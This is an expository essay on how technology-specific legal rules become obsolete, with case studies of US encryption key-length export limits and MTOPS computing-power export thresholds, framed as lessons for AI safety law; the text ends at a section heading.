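# How technology-specific rules become obsolete, and what that record means for AI safety law

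## What is a technology-specific rule, and when is a rule obsolete?

A technology-specific rule is a legal rule that names a particular technique, device, design or technical number. A technology-neutral rule describes a function, an effect or a harm, and applies no matter which technology produces it. Legislatures and agencies write both kinds, and lawyers have long argued over which lasts longer when technology changes. The argument matters again now that lawmakers are writing the first AI safety rules, some of which contain technical numbers.

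Two American safety standards for cars show the difference. The first, *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, is meant to reduce the deaths and injuries that happen when a driver lacks a clear view to the rear. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explained in a letter that carmakers must do this with an inside mirror and a driver's-side mirror "of unit magnification", which means flat glass that shows things at their true size. When someone asked whether a very slightly curved driver's-side mirror, with a radius of thirty metres and a magnification of 0.95, would be allowed if its field of view and mounting met the standard, NHTSA answered that the plain language did not allow it. On that wording, a camera and a screen could not replace the mirror either, however good the picture.

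The other standard concerns brakes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems* (1995) created Standard No. 135, which requires cars to stop within set distances and mostly lets engineers choose how. But the eCFR text measures stopping distance from the moment of "application of force to the brake control", which assumes that the car has such a control. Some new cars drive themselves and have no pedal, so this part of the rule is out of date for them. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that regulators have proposed to drop the requirement for a physical control in these cars and leave the stopping distances unchanged.

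### Where technology enters a rule

A rule can be tied to a technology through its scope, its duty or its numbers. The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act is tied to one through its scope, since it protects only the layouts of chips, and the mirror standard is tied to one through its duty. Numbers are easier to overlook. A stopping distance names no product, but Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) warns in *Recurring Dilemmas* that a badly chosen distance can favour one braking system by default. A threshold is a number above which a rule, or a stricter tier of it, applies. It can become outdated even when the rule's wording is still accurate.

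Few rules are purely specific or purely neutral. Bennett Moses shows this with an invented series of brake rules, which run from most to least specific. The first requires every vehicle to have ABS, the anti-lock braking system. The second requires vehicles to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. It treats all existing brakes alike but is unfair to a future car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The third requires drivers to avoid harmful collisions with any object they can see at a given distance, which allows the bouncing car but does not account for, say, a car that flies. The last is a duty to act so as to preserve human life. No invention could make that duty obsolete, but it is too general for carmakers to learn from it what to build.

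Broader rules make outcomes harder to predict, in road safety and elsewhere. In his 2001 essay *Does Technology Require New Law?*, David Friedman points out that one could settle every dispute about surrogacy or cloning by defining parentage in whatever way best serves the child. That rule would never need replacing, but nobody could predict its results at a reasonable cost, so legal systems use narrower rules and fall back on the broad principle in hard cases. Whether broader rules in fact last longer is disputed.

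How easily a rule can be updated also depends on who can change its wording. Usually only a legislature can amend a statute. An agency can amend its own regulations as long as it stays within the powers a statute gives it, so NHTSA, which issued both car standards, can rewrite a stopping distance without going back to Congress. In the European Union, a law can let the Commission change the law's non-essential parts by delegated act, without a new legislative procedure. Courts can interpret all these rules but cannot openly redraft them. A technical number is therefore easier to change in a regulation than in a statute, though the change may still be slow.

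### Four ways of failing

Lawyers often call rules obsolete but rarely explain what they mean. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, tried to infer the meaning from how writers use the word. He searched four databases, in English, Portuguese and Spanish, for works that apply "obsolete" or related words to legal rules, followed their references, and ended up with 62 works from 1930 to 2024.

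Salvador starts from the assumptions lawmakers make when they design a rule for the world they know. New York, for example, requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which makes sense if a car is out of control when nobody is holding the wheel. That assumption fails for a car that steers itself, so the requirement loses its reason. Salvador considers a rule obsolete when changed circumstances have undone its assumptions and made it less likely to produce "predominantly desirable social effects". This includes rules that have become less likely to do what lawmakers wanted, and rules that still work as intended but now do more harm than good. He identifies four ways rules become obsolete.

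People may stop obeying the rule. Friedman's example is copyright, because the internet made copying cheap and enforcement expensive. Before 1891, British authors had no copyright in the United States, yet some earned more there than at home, because by the time a pirate had set the type by hand, the authorised publisher had sold his copies. Photographic reproduction removed that lead. Technology can also make enforcement cheaper, as search engines did by making copied text easy to find.

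A rule may stop serving its purpose even when everyone obeys it. American wiretapping law protected messages from interception while they were in transit. The Secret Service seized a computer belonging to the publisher Steve Jackson Games, then read and deleted e-mails stored on it. The court found no violation of that law because the messages were not in transit, so the law did not protect the private messages that people had come to store on computers.

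A rule can become obsolete because its purpose has lapsed. A California provision of 1872 conclusively presumed that a child born to a wife living with her husband was his, unless he was impotent. Salvador reads the rule as a way to avoid speculation about paternity, and concludes that reliable tests made it unnecessary. This is the least secure of his examples, because whether a purpose has lapsed depends on which purpose one attributes to the lawmakers. Friedman traces the rule back to a 1777 judgment in which Lord Mansfield justified it by "decency, morality" and policy rather than by the difficulty of proof. If the aim was to stop spouses from disowning children, cheap DNA tests make the rule more useful.

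Finally, the rule may do harm. The old property doctrine of *ad coelum* gave a landowner the air above the land "up to the heavens". It did no harm until there were aeroplanes, when applying it strictly would have made every flight a trespass. American courts were able to drop the doctrine because judges had made it.

A single rule can fail in several of these ways at once, and people tend to stop obeying a rule that looks pointless or harmful. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Broader wording would have brought stored e-mail within the wiretapping law, but it would not have helped copyright law, which already covered the copying that people did anyway. Salvador does not offer a way to measure obsolescence. One can count infringements, but deciding what is "desirable" requires judgment, and he accepts that two evaluators with different views of a rule's aim may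 disagree about whether it is obsolete.

### Two earlier tests

Almost twenty years before, Bennett Moses had proposed that technology makes a rule obsolete when it replaces the conduct the rule governs, removes the facts that justified the rule, or makes the rule too costly to enforce. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example of the first. Congress wrote it to compensate copyright owners for copying on digital tape, and the copying moved to the internet. Her example of the second is a set of American state laws meant to keep the range open for cattle, which let farmers recover for trampled crops only if they had put up a lawful fence. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap, farmers enclosed the land, and the laws no longer kept the range open. Her examples of the third include bans on drugs in sport when the drugs are undetectable. Friedman had published a very similar list in 2001.

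Salvador's newer account of obsolescence is broader than Bennett Moses's, as the stored e-mail case shows. Bennett Moses separates obsolescence from what she calls targeting, the problem of a rule that catches new things it should not or misses new things it should catch. She would consider the wiretapping law under-inclusive and perhaps not obsolete, but Salvador counts it as obsolete. His usage suits anyone who wants to know how a rule fared over time, because a statute that misses most of the conduct it was written for has failed, even if its problem is targeting.

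In *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982), Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, considered a statute obsolete when it could no longer win a majority in the legislature and no longer fit the "legal topography", meaning the case law, newer statutes and constitutional principles around it. Such statutes survive through inertia, since no legislature repeals a law until a strong enough group objects to it. According to Ronald Benton Brown's 1983 review of the book, Calabresi thought judges dealt with outdated statutes by straining their meaning or striking them down as vague or unconstitutional, while hiding the real reason. Calabresi suggested that courts should be able to declare a statute out of date openly, and then alter it, nullify it, or enforce it while calling on the legislature to reconsider.

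Brown objected that this assumes the answer to the main question, whether judges or legislators should have the last word, and American courts never fully adopted the idea. Checking a technical rule's fit with the surrounding law also can't show that the rule is obsolete if the surrounding law has aged at the same rate. For example, a wiretapping statute may fit well with other statutes from the age of the telephone.

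### The pacing problem as a claim

The usual explanation for this is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than lawmaking institutions can respond. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Dickinson (2026) makes a strong version of the claim in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that American agencies must satisfy so many analytical requirements and prepare for so much litigation that a rule aimed at one form of digital deception may be useless by the time it takes effect. He concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to old general law on fraud, injury and contract.

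This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The claim is that rulemaking is slow and that rules quickly stop fitting, and Dickinson relies on selected cases for the second part. *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (Aspray and Doty, 2023) treats the whole claim as open to argument, presenting twelve arguments for it and seven criticisms. Testing the claim on a particular rule requires knowing when the rule was made, when it first clearly failed to fit, and when it was repaired.

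Much new technology causes no legal problems. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, calls the problems that do arise "relatively rare and quite specific". Existing traffic law applies to cars with electric windows, for example. A Massachusetts court had little difficulty treating a name typed at the end of an e-mail as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted names typed on telegrams.

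Not every failing rule is obsolete, since some were bad on the day they passed. Salvador and Bennett Moses both attribute design defects to the drafter and obsolescence to a change the drafter did not foresee. Bennett Moses clarifies this by separating two kinds of doubt about a rule's words. A careful drafter could have settled whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers roller skates, but no drafter could have settled the question for every machine not yet invented.

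Real cases are less clear-cut. The stored e-mails in the Steve Jackson Games case did have some protection under a separate, weaker part of the same 1986 legislation, so Congress had considered stored messages and chosen to protect them less. Afterwards, more of people's correspondence came to be held in storage. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also passed in 1986, is a similarly mixed case. Congress aimed it at hackers, but Dickinson recounts how its ban on exceeding "authorized access" later threatened employees who checked private e-mail at work, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Computers had spread by then, but the phrase was vague from the start, and Congress itself extended the Act to practically every connected computer in 1996. Dickinson presents the Act as a warning against writing special laws for new technology, yet its trouble came from overly broad wording.

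Every history of outdated law also calls for caution because scholars write about technical rules that failed and rarely about those that kept working. Salvador found his 62 works by searching for the word "obsolete", so they can show how rules fail but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would require listing all the technology-specific rules made in some year and tracking what happened to each. The mirror standard would be on that list. It names a device and even a magnification, it excluded a mirror with a barely visible curve, and it has required flat glass on the driver's side since 1968.

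## What happened to the limits on exporting encryption?

The American limits on exporting encryption make a good first case because they were based on a number, the length of the key, that outsiders could test in public. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and its length is the number of bits. Someone without the key can still try every possible key, an attack called brute force. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. If the cipher offers no shortcut, a machine that can try every 40-bit key in an hour needs about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

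### Why forty bits

For decades after the Second World War, the United States classed encryption as a munition. The State Department kept it on the US Munitions List and relied mainly on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Until 1983, every export needed its own licence. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress, officials used the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they knew they could not stop for good, and to see and influence what companies were building.

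In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on a faster route to export approval for mass-market programs that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. The detailed conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter and never in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, which meant the department could change them without inviting public comment. The Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

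The 40-bit keys allowed for export were weak from the start. In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), Diffie and Landau, two critics of the controls, one of them an inventor of public-key cryptography, estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break such a key in a month or so. That weakness was useful to the NSA, but even weak encryption got in its way, because an agency scanning the world's traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) quotes the journalist Steven Levy, who described export-grade products as protecting users from "casual intruders but not from the [g]overnment itself". The limit therefore relied on a large gap in computing power between the government and everybody else.

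### Breaking the keys in public

That gap narrowed quickly. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, decrypted an order form that a browser had sent to Netscape's online shop in its "secure" mode. He found the key by brute force on ordinary office and university machines, after trying slightly more than half the possibilities. The next January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with one computer. The table compares these and later results with the limit in force at the time.

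| Date | Key broken | Equipment | Time | Key length that exporters could ship with little formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | 40 bits |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days | 40 bits |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 networked workstations | 3.5 hours | 40 bits, or 56 with a key-recovery commitment |
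| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers | Under 5 months | 40 bits, or 56 with a key-recovery commitment |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours | 40 bits, or 56 with a key-recovery commitment |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes | 56 bits |

The first two results come from the National Research Council, and the 3.5-hour figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). *Encryption Technology* also reports the 22-hour result but dates it to July 1998, which conflates two events. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key with a machine it had built for the purpose. The 22-hour result came six months later, when volunteers across the internet joined in.

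The government wanted exported products to be breakable, so none of this proved that the 40-bit limit had failed by the government's own standard. But students could now break the products too, which made them hard to sell to foreign banks and manufacturers and gave American companies a concrete demonstration to take to Congress.

### From forty to fifty-six, with a condition

The Council's report came out in May 1996, between the second and third results. It recommended that products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher the government adopted for its own unclassified data in 1977, should be easy to export, and that officials should raise the limit periodically. The Council judged DES "good enough" for most uses and likely to stay so for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations could sustain brute-force attacks on it. The Council estimated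 that processor speeds double every eighteen months, which makes a search about a thousand times easier every fifteen years. At that rate, faster processors would take twenty-four years to offset the sixteen extra bits.

Two years later, a small non-profit group used a purpose-built machine to break DES in under three days. The Council was still roughly right about ordinary thieves, who would not spend a quarter of a million dollars to decrypt an order form. But its forecast of who could mount an attack failed much sooner than it expected, because purpose-built machines test keys far faster than general-purpose computers of the same price.

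The Clinton administration accepted 56-bit keys on condition of key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that police or intelligence agencies can obtain with legal authority. The administration had tried the idea in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would hold the spare keys. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the chip. In 1995 the administration offered easier export for keys of up to 64 bits if the maker arranged for someone to hold the spares, but few companies wanted that either.

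On 30 December 1996 the State Department transferred control over exports of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose lists cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they submitted a plan for developing or marketing key-recovery products. They had to renew the permission every six months, and renewal depended on meeting the milestones in the plan. Companies could export products that already had key recovery whatever their key length.

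The scheme depended on other countries building key recovery too, and they declined. According to Kehl and colleagues, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development refused to endorse it in 1997, the European Commission rejected it later that year, and a group of leading cryptographers concluded that such systems were less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption. The two years ended on 31 December 1998, the day the Bureau published *Encryption Items* (1998), which dropped the plans and milestones. After one technical review, companies could now export most 56-bit products to any country except seven that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Banks, insurers, hospitals and online shops in listed countries could buy keys of any length.

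The United States freed 56-bit encryption for export five months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had publicly broken a 56-bit key, so the new limit was out of date the day it took effect. That same month, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, also agreed to free all products of up to 56 bits and mass-market products of up to 64. This tightened the rules for mass-market software, whose key length the group had not previously limited. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) called the change essential to close loopholes.

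### Giving up the number

Congress was by then considering a bill, known as SAFE, that would lift the limits on most encryption exports. Five House committees approved versions of it in 1999, although two made it much more restrictive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001). On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would loosen the regulations itself. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave way because a statute would have left it with less control over exports. They add that Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change, was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

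The resulting rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to any non-government buyer outside the seven embargoed countries, and could also sell retail products to governments. Programmers could publish open-source code on the internet if they e-mailed the Bureau the code's location. In October 2000, after the European Union had freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the Bureau let companies export to the EU and eight other countries without the usual thirty-day wait, as its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains.

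The new rules distinguished exports by the type of buyer and the way the product was sold. A program sold in shops no longer needed a licence, but network equipment for a foreign government still did. Diffie and Landau call this a "clever compromise", because national communication systems were the NSA's main target. The technical review also preserved the controls' second purpose, which was to show officials what companies were making. Licence applications fell from 1,749 in the 1999 fiscal year to 1,094 in the next, and the Bureau refused only nine.

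### Browsers, foreign rivals and the courts

The export limits also left many Americans with weaker encryption, although American law never restricted what they could use within the country. A company that made half its sales abroad needed an exportable product, and selling a stronger version at home as well meant extra marketing and support. Netscape offered its browser as a free download with 40-bit encryption and as a boxed product with keys of up to 128 bits. Most American users had the weaker version because downloading was easier. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module that customers could replace, but the Council expected many of them to keep it. Most sites distributing Kerberos, a system for checking users' identities, removed all its encryption code to avoid the rules, even though the rules favoured products that only verify identity.

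Foreign competition is harder to assess. The software firm Trusted Information Systems counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in 1997, and a George Washington University study counted more than 800 from 35 countries in 1999. The Economic Strategy Institute forecast in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. These figures came out during a lobbying campaign, and product counts are weak evidence of quality or sales. When the Council read the manuals of some foreign products, it found a British one that accepted a key of a single character. American products were not clearly better, since an amateur reviewer got into the "protected" files of four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours. The main thing foreign firms lacked was general software with built-in encryption, and a study by the Commerce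 Department and the NSA found no such foreign product in early 1996.

The controls also covered source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it, but treated printed and electronic copies differently. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing the code printed in it. The department allowed the book but refused the disk. The Commerce Department's 1996 rule kept this distinction but reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read. In 1997 volunteers exported the source code of PGP, a popular program for encrypting e-mail, as printed books and scanned it in Europe.

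Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. He won in a federal district court, and in 1999 the appeals court agreed, but it then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because after the January 2000 rules the government persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, lost at first. In April 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment does protect source code and sent his case back for reconsideration under the new rules. Neither case produced a final ruling that the controls were unconstitutional, but Diffie and Landau count the risk of losing in the Supreme Court among the pressures on the government.

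### Did the controls work?

The government never promised that export controls would keep strong encryption from the world forever, so the controls should be judged by whether they delayed its spread. The National Research Council, which wanted the controls relaxed, thought they had noticeably slowed its use. American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales, the controls kept strong encryption out of their exports, and few foreign firms filled the gap. A large share of the traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

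The Council also saw the weakness in this evidence. Few Americans used encryption either, though they were free to buy it, so indifference to security may explain much of the delay. But the controls had also weakened the products sold in the United States, so they may have been partly responsible for low use there too. The Council attributed the delay to some combination of the two causes, and nothing published since shows more exactly how much each contributed. The Council was clearer about the hardest targets. Major powers used their own ciphers, which no American export rule could affect.

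Diffie and Landau say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, although both then worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had good reason to call it a failure. That success came when officials were licensing a few specialised devices one by one for a tiny market. The 40-bit limit began at about the end of those forty years, in the decade when the policy collapsed.

The Bureau's own assessments are weaker evidence. The law required it to judge each year whether the controls would achieve their purpose. In early 2000 it said the controls could be very effective because few countries could make sophisticated encryption. A year later it reported that the number of such countries was growing, but it again concluded that the controls could be very effective. Its reasons this time were that the growth was mostly among friendly nations and that a few large companies supplied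 much of the market. Because the Bureau reached the same conclusion from opposite facts, its assessments give little reason for confidence. It also admitted that it had difficulty detecting transfers over the internet.

According to Diffie and Landau, the export policy assumed that software was a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, whom officials could refuse a licence. But open-source programs came from loose groups of volunteers in many countries. If an operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers elsewhere could add it. Raising the key-length limit from 40 bits to 56, or to 64, did not solve this problem.

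### Why the repair took four and a half years

Doligez's result in 1995 was the first clear public evidence that the 40-bit limit was out of date, but the government didn't abandon key length as the main test until January 2000. The Council blamed part of the delay on policymaking being slower than product development. It noted that the rules had not changed significantly between 1992 and 1996, which was long enough for several generations of software.

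Dickinson's explanation, that analysis and litigation hold agencies up, fits this case badly. The 40-bit conditions were in a newsletter that the State Department could rewrite at will. The rules of 1996, 1998 and 2000 all took effect on the day they were published, and the Bureau did not have to invite comments first, because the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from that requirement. Officials could have raised the limit in 1995 but chose not to, because the NSA and the police wanted breakable encryption and industry did not, and the administration spent years trying to get key recovery in exchange for longer keys. A clause requiring regular updates would have made that dispute public sooner, but would not have resolved it.

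### What the limits left behind

Some effects of the rule outlasted it. Besides limiting the main cipher to 40 bits, the 1992 conditions capped the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key at 512 bits. Public-key systems need much longer keys for the same strength, so the two numbers are not comparable. Makers of browsers and web servers built these "export-grade" options into their software, and many left them there after 2000 for compatibility. In 2015 researchers disclosed two weaknesses, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that let an attacker sitting between a browser and a website force the connection to use 512-bit keys, even when both sides preferred strong encryption. By then such keys were cheap to break, and browser makers and website operators had to remove options that had served no purpose for fifteen years.

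*Key Length*, guidance from the renamed export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that control still begins above 56 bits for ordinary ciphers, above 512 bits for the older kind of public key and above 112 bits for elliptic-curve systems. Phones, browsers and messaging programs routinely use 128 or 256 bits, so almost every product now sold exceeds the threshold. Exceptions therefore determine which products need a licence, above all the one for mass-market products and the licence exception that the Bureau created in December 1998. The Bureau revised the encryption entry again in 2021, along with 21 others. Its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) stated that, except as spelled out in the rule, the changes would not affect the number of licence applications.

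Since 2019 the list has also covered post-quantum cryptography, meaning ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers (Federal Register, 2019). The drafters had no settled way to say which post-quantum key is equivalent to 56 bits. A law firm note, ArentFox Schiff's *Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms! Air Launch Platforms!*, explains that the entry therefore now refers to a "described security algorithm", which a technical note defines. For post-quantum ciphers, the technical note names the mathematical problems on which their security rests instead of giving a number.

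The wording appears in the list that the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department publishes, which follows the same international text. It covers ciphers based on lattices, on random codes and on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and gives examples of each. A cipher based on another kind of problem would fall outside the wording until the member countries amended it. One of the examples is still Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation, which two Belgian researchers broke in 2022 in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

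## What happened to computing-power limits in export law?

The United States also used a numerical limit to control exports of fast computers. Officials raised this limit repeatedly, whereas they kept the key-length limit for encryption long after students could break keys of that length. Computer exports are therefore a better test of whether regular updating can keep a technical limit useful.

### Why fast computers needed a licence

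During the Cold War there were only a few supercomputers, and American firms made nearly all of them. The United States and its allies did not want the Soviet bloc to have them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the other main producer, agreed to coordinate sales to the rest of the world. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, describes military uses including weapons design, battlefield modelling and simulated nuclear tests.

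Nuclear weapons caused the most concern. A country that has already tested bombs can feed the results into a simulation and improve its designs with fewer tests, which also makes the work harder for others to detect. Without test data, a fast computer is much less useful. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, summarises a Department of Energy study which concluded that fast computers would help China's weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned testing. The study also concluded that a new nuclear state could design its simple weapons on personal computers.

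From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters used an official formula to calculate the rating from the design of the machine and its processors, without having to run any program on it. The rating was an upper limit on speed, and how close a computer came to it depended on the task. The method suited regulators because it gave each computer a single number that officials could check, whatever software the buyer planned to use. In 1992 the department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS, and exporters needed a licence to sell one. In 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS.

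### How the line rose

A new system took effect in January 1996 and divided countries into four tiers. Buyers in tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while countries in tier 4, such as Iran and Libya, could buy essentially nothing. Tier 3 had about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence for a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one above 7,000. The table gives the civilian threshold, which applied to every buyer in tier 3 from August 2000.

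| Announced | Licence line (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous line | Months since previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | 42 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | 6 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 12 |

The limit rose about 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. The National Research Council expected processor speeds to double slightly more slowly, every 18 months. But the limit stayed the same for the first three and a half years. The whole increase came in the last two and a half, when it doubled about every six months.

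GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains how officials chose the August 2000 limit. They asked the industry which machines it would soon sell in large numbers and set the limit just above them. Manufacturers expected to sell a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000 MTOPS that autumn and an eight-processor one rated at 26,000 early the next year, so officials set the limit at 28,000. The later limit of 190,000 was based on a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which were about as fast as those in the four-processor machine. Most of the sevenfold rise therefore came from officials changing their view of how many processors an ordinary computer has.

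McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the limit had stayed at its 1996 level, a civilian in China would have needed an American licence to buy many of them.

### Why a higher number did not help

Raising the limit freed ordinary computers from licensing, but it did little to keep computing power from the countries that worried Washington. Engineers can use standard network equipment to link many cheap computers into a cluster that shares a calculation. In May 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the civilian limit was 7,000. Fifteen months later the limit reached 28,000. Each computer in such a cluster was still far below it, and nobody needed a licence to export them.

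Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. It found that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost and that the software needed was widely available. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective. In Salvador's terms, the rule no longer served its purpose even though exporters obeyed it.

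But clusters could not fully replace supercomputers. According to Livermore, they performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some calculations also cannot be split between computers, and industry experts thought the world bought only about 300 computers a year of the type those calculations need. A licensing threshold could still have had some effect on those sales, but this was a much smaller purpose than the rule's original one.

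Government experts and manufacturers told GAO that the unit itself, MTOPS, was "outdated and invalid" for deciding which computers needed a licence. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other processors. As a result, two computers with the same real performance could fall on opposite sides of the licensing threshold. The unit had become outdated quickly. In December 1997 a group of officials, manufacturers and academics had judged it still effective for a single processor, though they found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. They had advised officials to re-examine any such measure every two years.

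GAO collected twelve alternatives to the computing-power limit. One was to count processors instead, so that officials would not have to raise the limit whenever chips became faster, but the industry could not agree on what counts as one processor. Another was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to make the Top 500, a public ranking of the world's fastest machines, so that the limit would rise automatically as those machines improved. No one had tested whether the ideas were feasible, and most of them did not address clusters.

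### The number in the statute

Congress had meanwhile put part of the system into statute. After the 1996 changes, Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1997 investigators found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute, which returned it that November. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 became law the same month. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly a response to the Cox committee's investigation of transfers of American technology to China, but the House did not create that committee until 1998.

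The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Officials also had to check on each of these computers after delivery. To raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the President had to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months.

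The wait applied to this notification level, while the President could change the licence line immediately, so the two numbers diverged. In August 2000 President Clinton raised both to 28,000, but the new notification level did not take effect until 26 February 2001. By then he had already announced a licence line of 85,000, so the notification level was outdated from the start. The original 2,000 would have been even more outdated, since by August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor alone scored 3,000 to 4,000.

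The requirement to check computers after delivery also caused problems. By January 2002, American officials in China had about 700 checks outstanding, some of them on computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled, and the Chinese government decided when the checks could take place.

In January 2001 Clinton said that he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard to base them on, but that the act required him to keep them. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that only a change in the statute could replace MTOPS. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207.

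### Did the President raise the line too easily?

GAO thought the measure was outdated, but also that presidents had raised the limit without showing that this was safe. The 1998 act required each justification for raising it to cover the availability of similar computers from other countries, all potential military uses of the computers, and the effect on national security. The August 2000 justification mentioned only 22 of the 172 military uses that an earlier government study had identified for computers up to the new limit.

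GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) showed that the rise to 190,000 MTOPS had even weaker support. A letter from a coalition of computer companies prompted it. In justifying the rise, the President named ten manufacturers and predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Commerce had not studied the foreign supply itself because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally. Little business was at stake, since exporters had applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 or more in 2001, and Commerce had approved 15. Defense Department data showed that computers at or below 190,000 met 98 percent of the American military's computing needs.

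GAO also pointed out that a higher limit would let countries buy complete machines as powerful as the clusters they had struggled to build. The State Department replied that clusters had already made control impossible. Both arguments have some force. A country that could build a cluster might still prefer a machine that came with a manufacturer's software and support, but requiring a licence for the machine would have delayed the country's work without stopping it.

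Defense officials and GAO disagreed more fundamentally about what the limit should be based on. The officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 by looking at the market and at what they thought the government could control. GAO wanted the figure to reflect what a buyer could do with the computer. A limit based on what the government can control has to rise as fast computers become common, but one based on what buyers could do has little reason to rise, because a particular warhead calculation needs the same amount of arithmetic however fast newer computers become.

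The government's 1998 study examined which countries could use fast computers for which weapons, but American security agencies provided few answers. It is therefore impossible to say how much the limits on computing power, whether low or high, slowed anyone's weapons programme.

### A new unit that left out clusters

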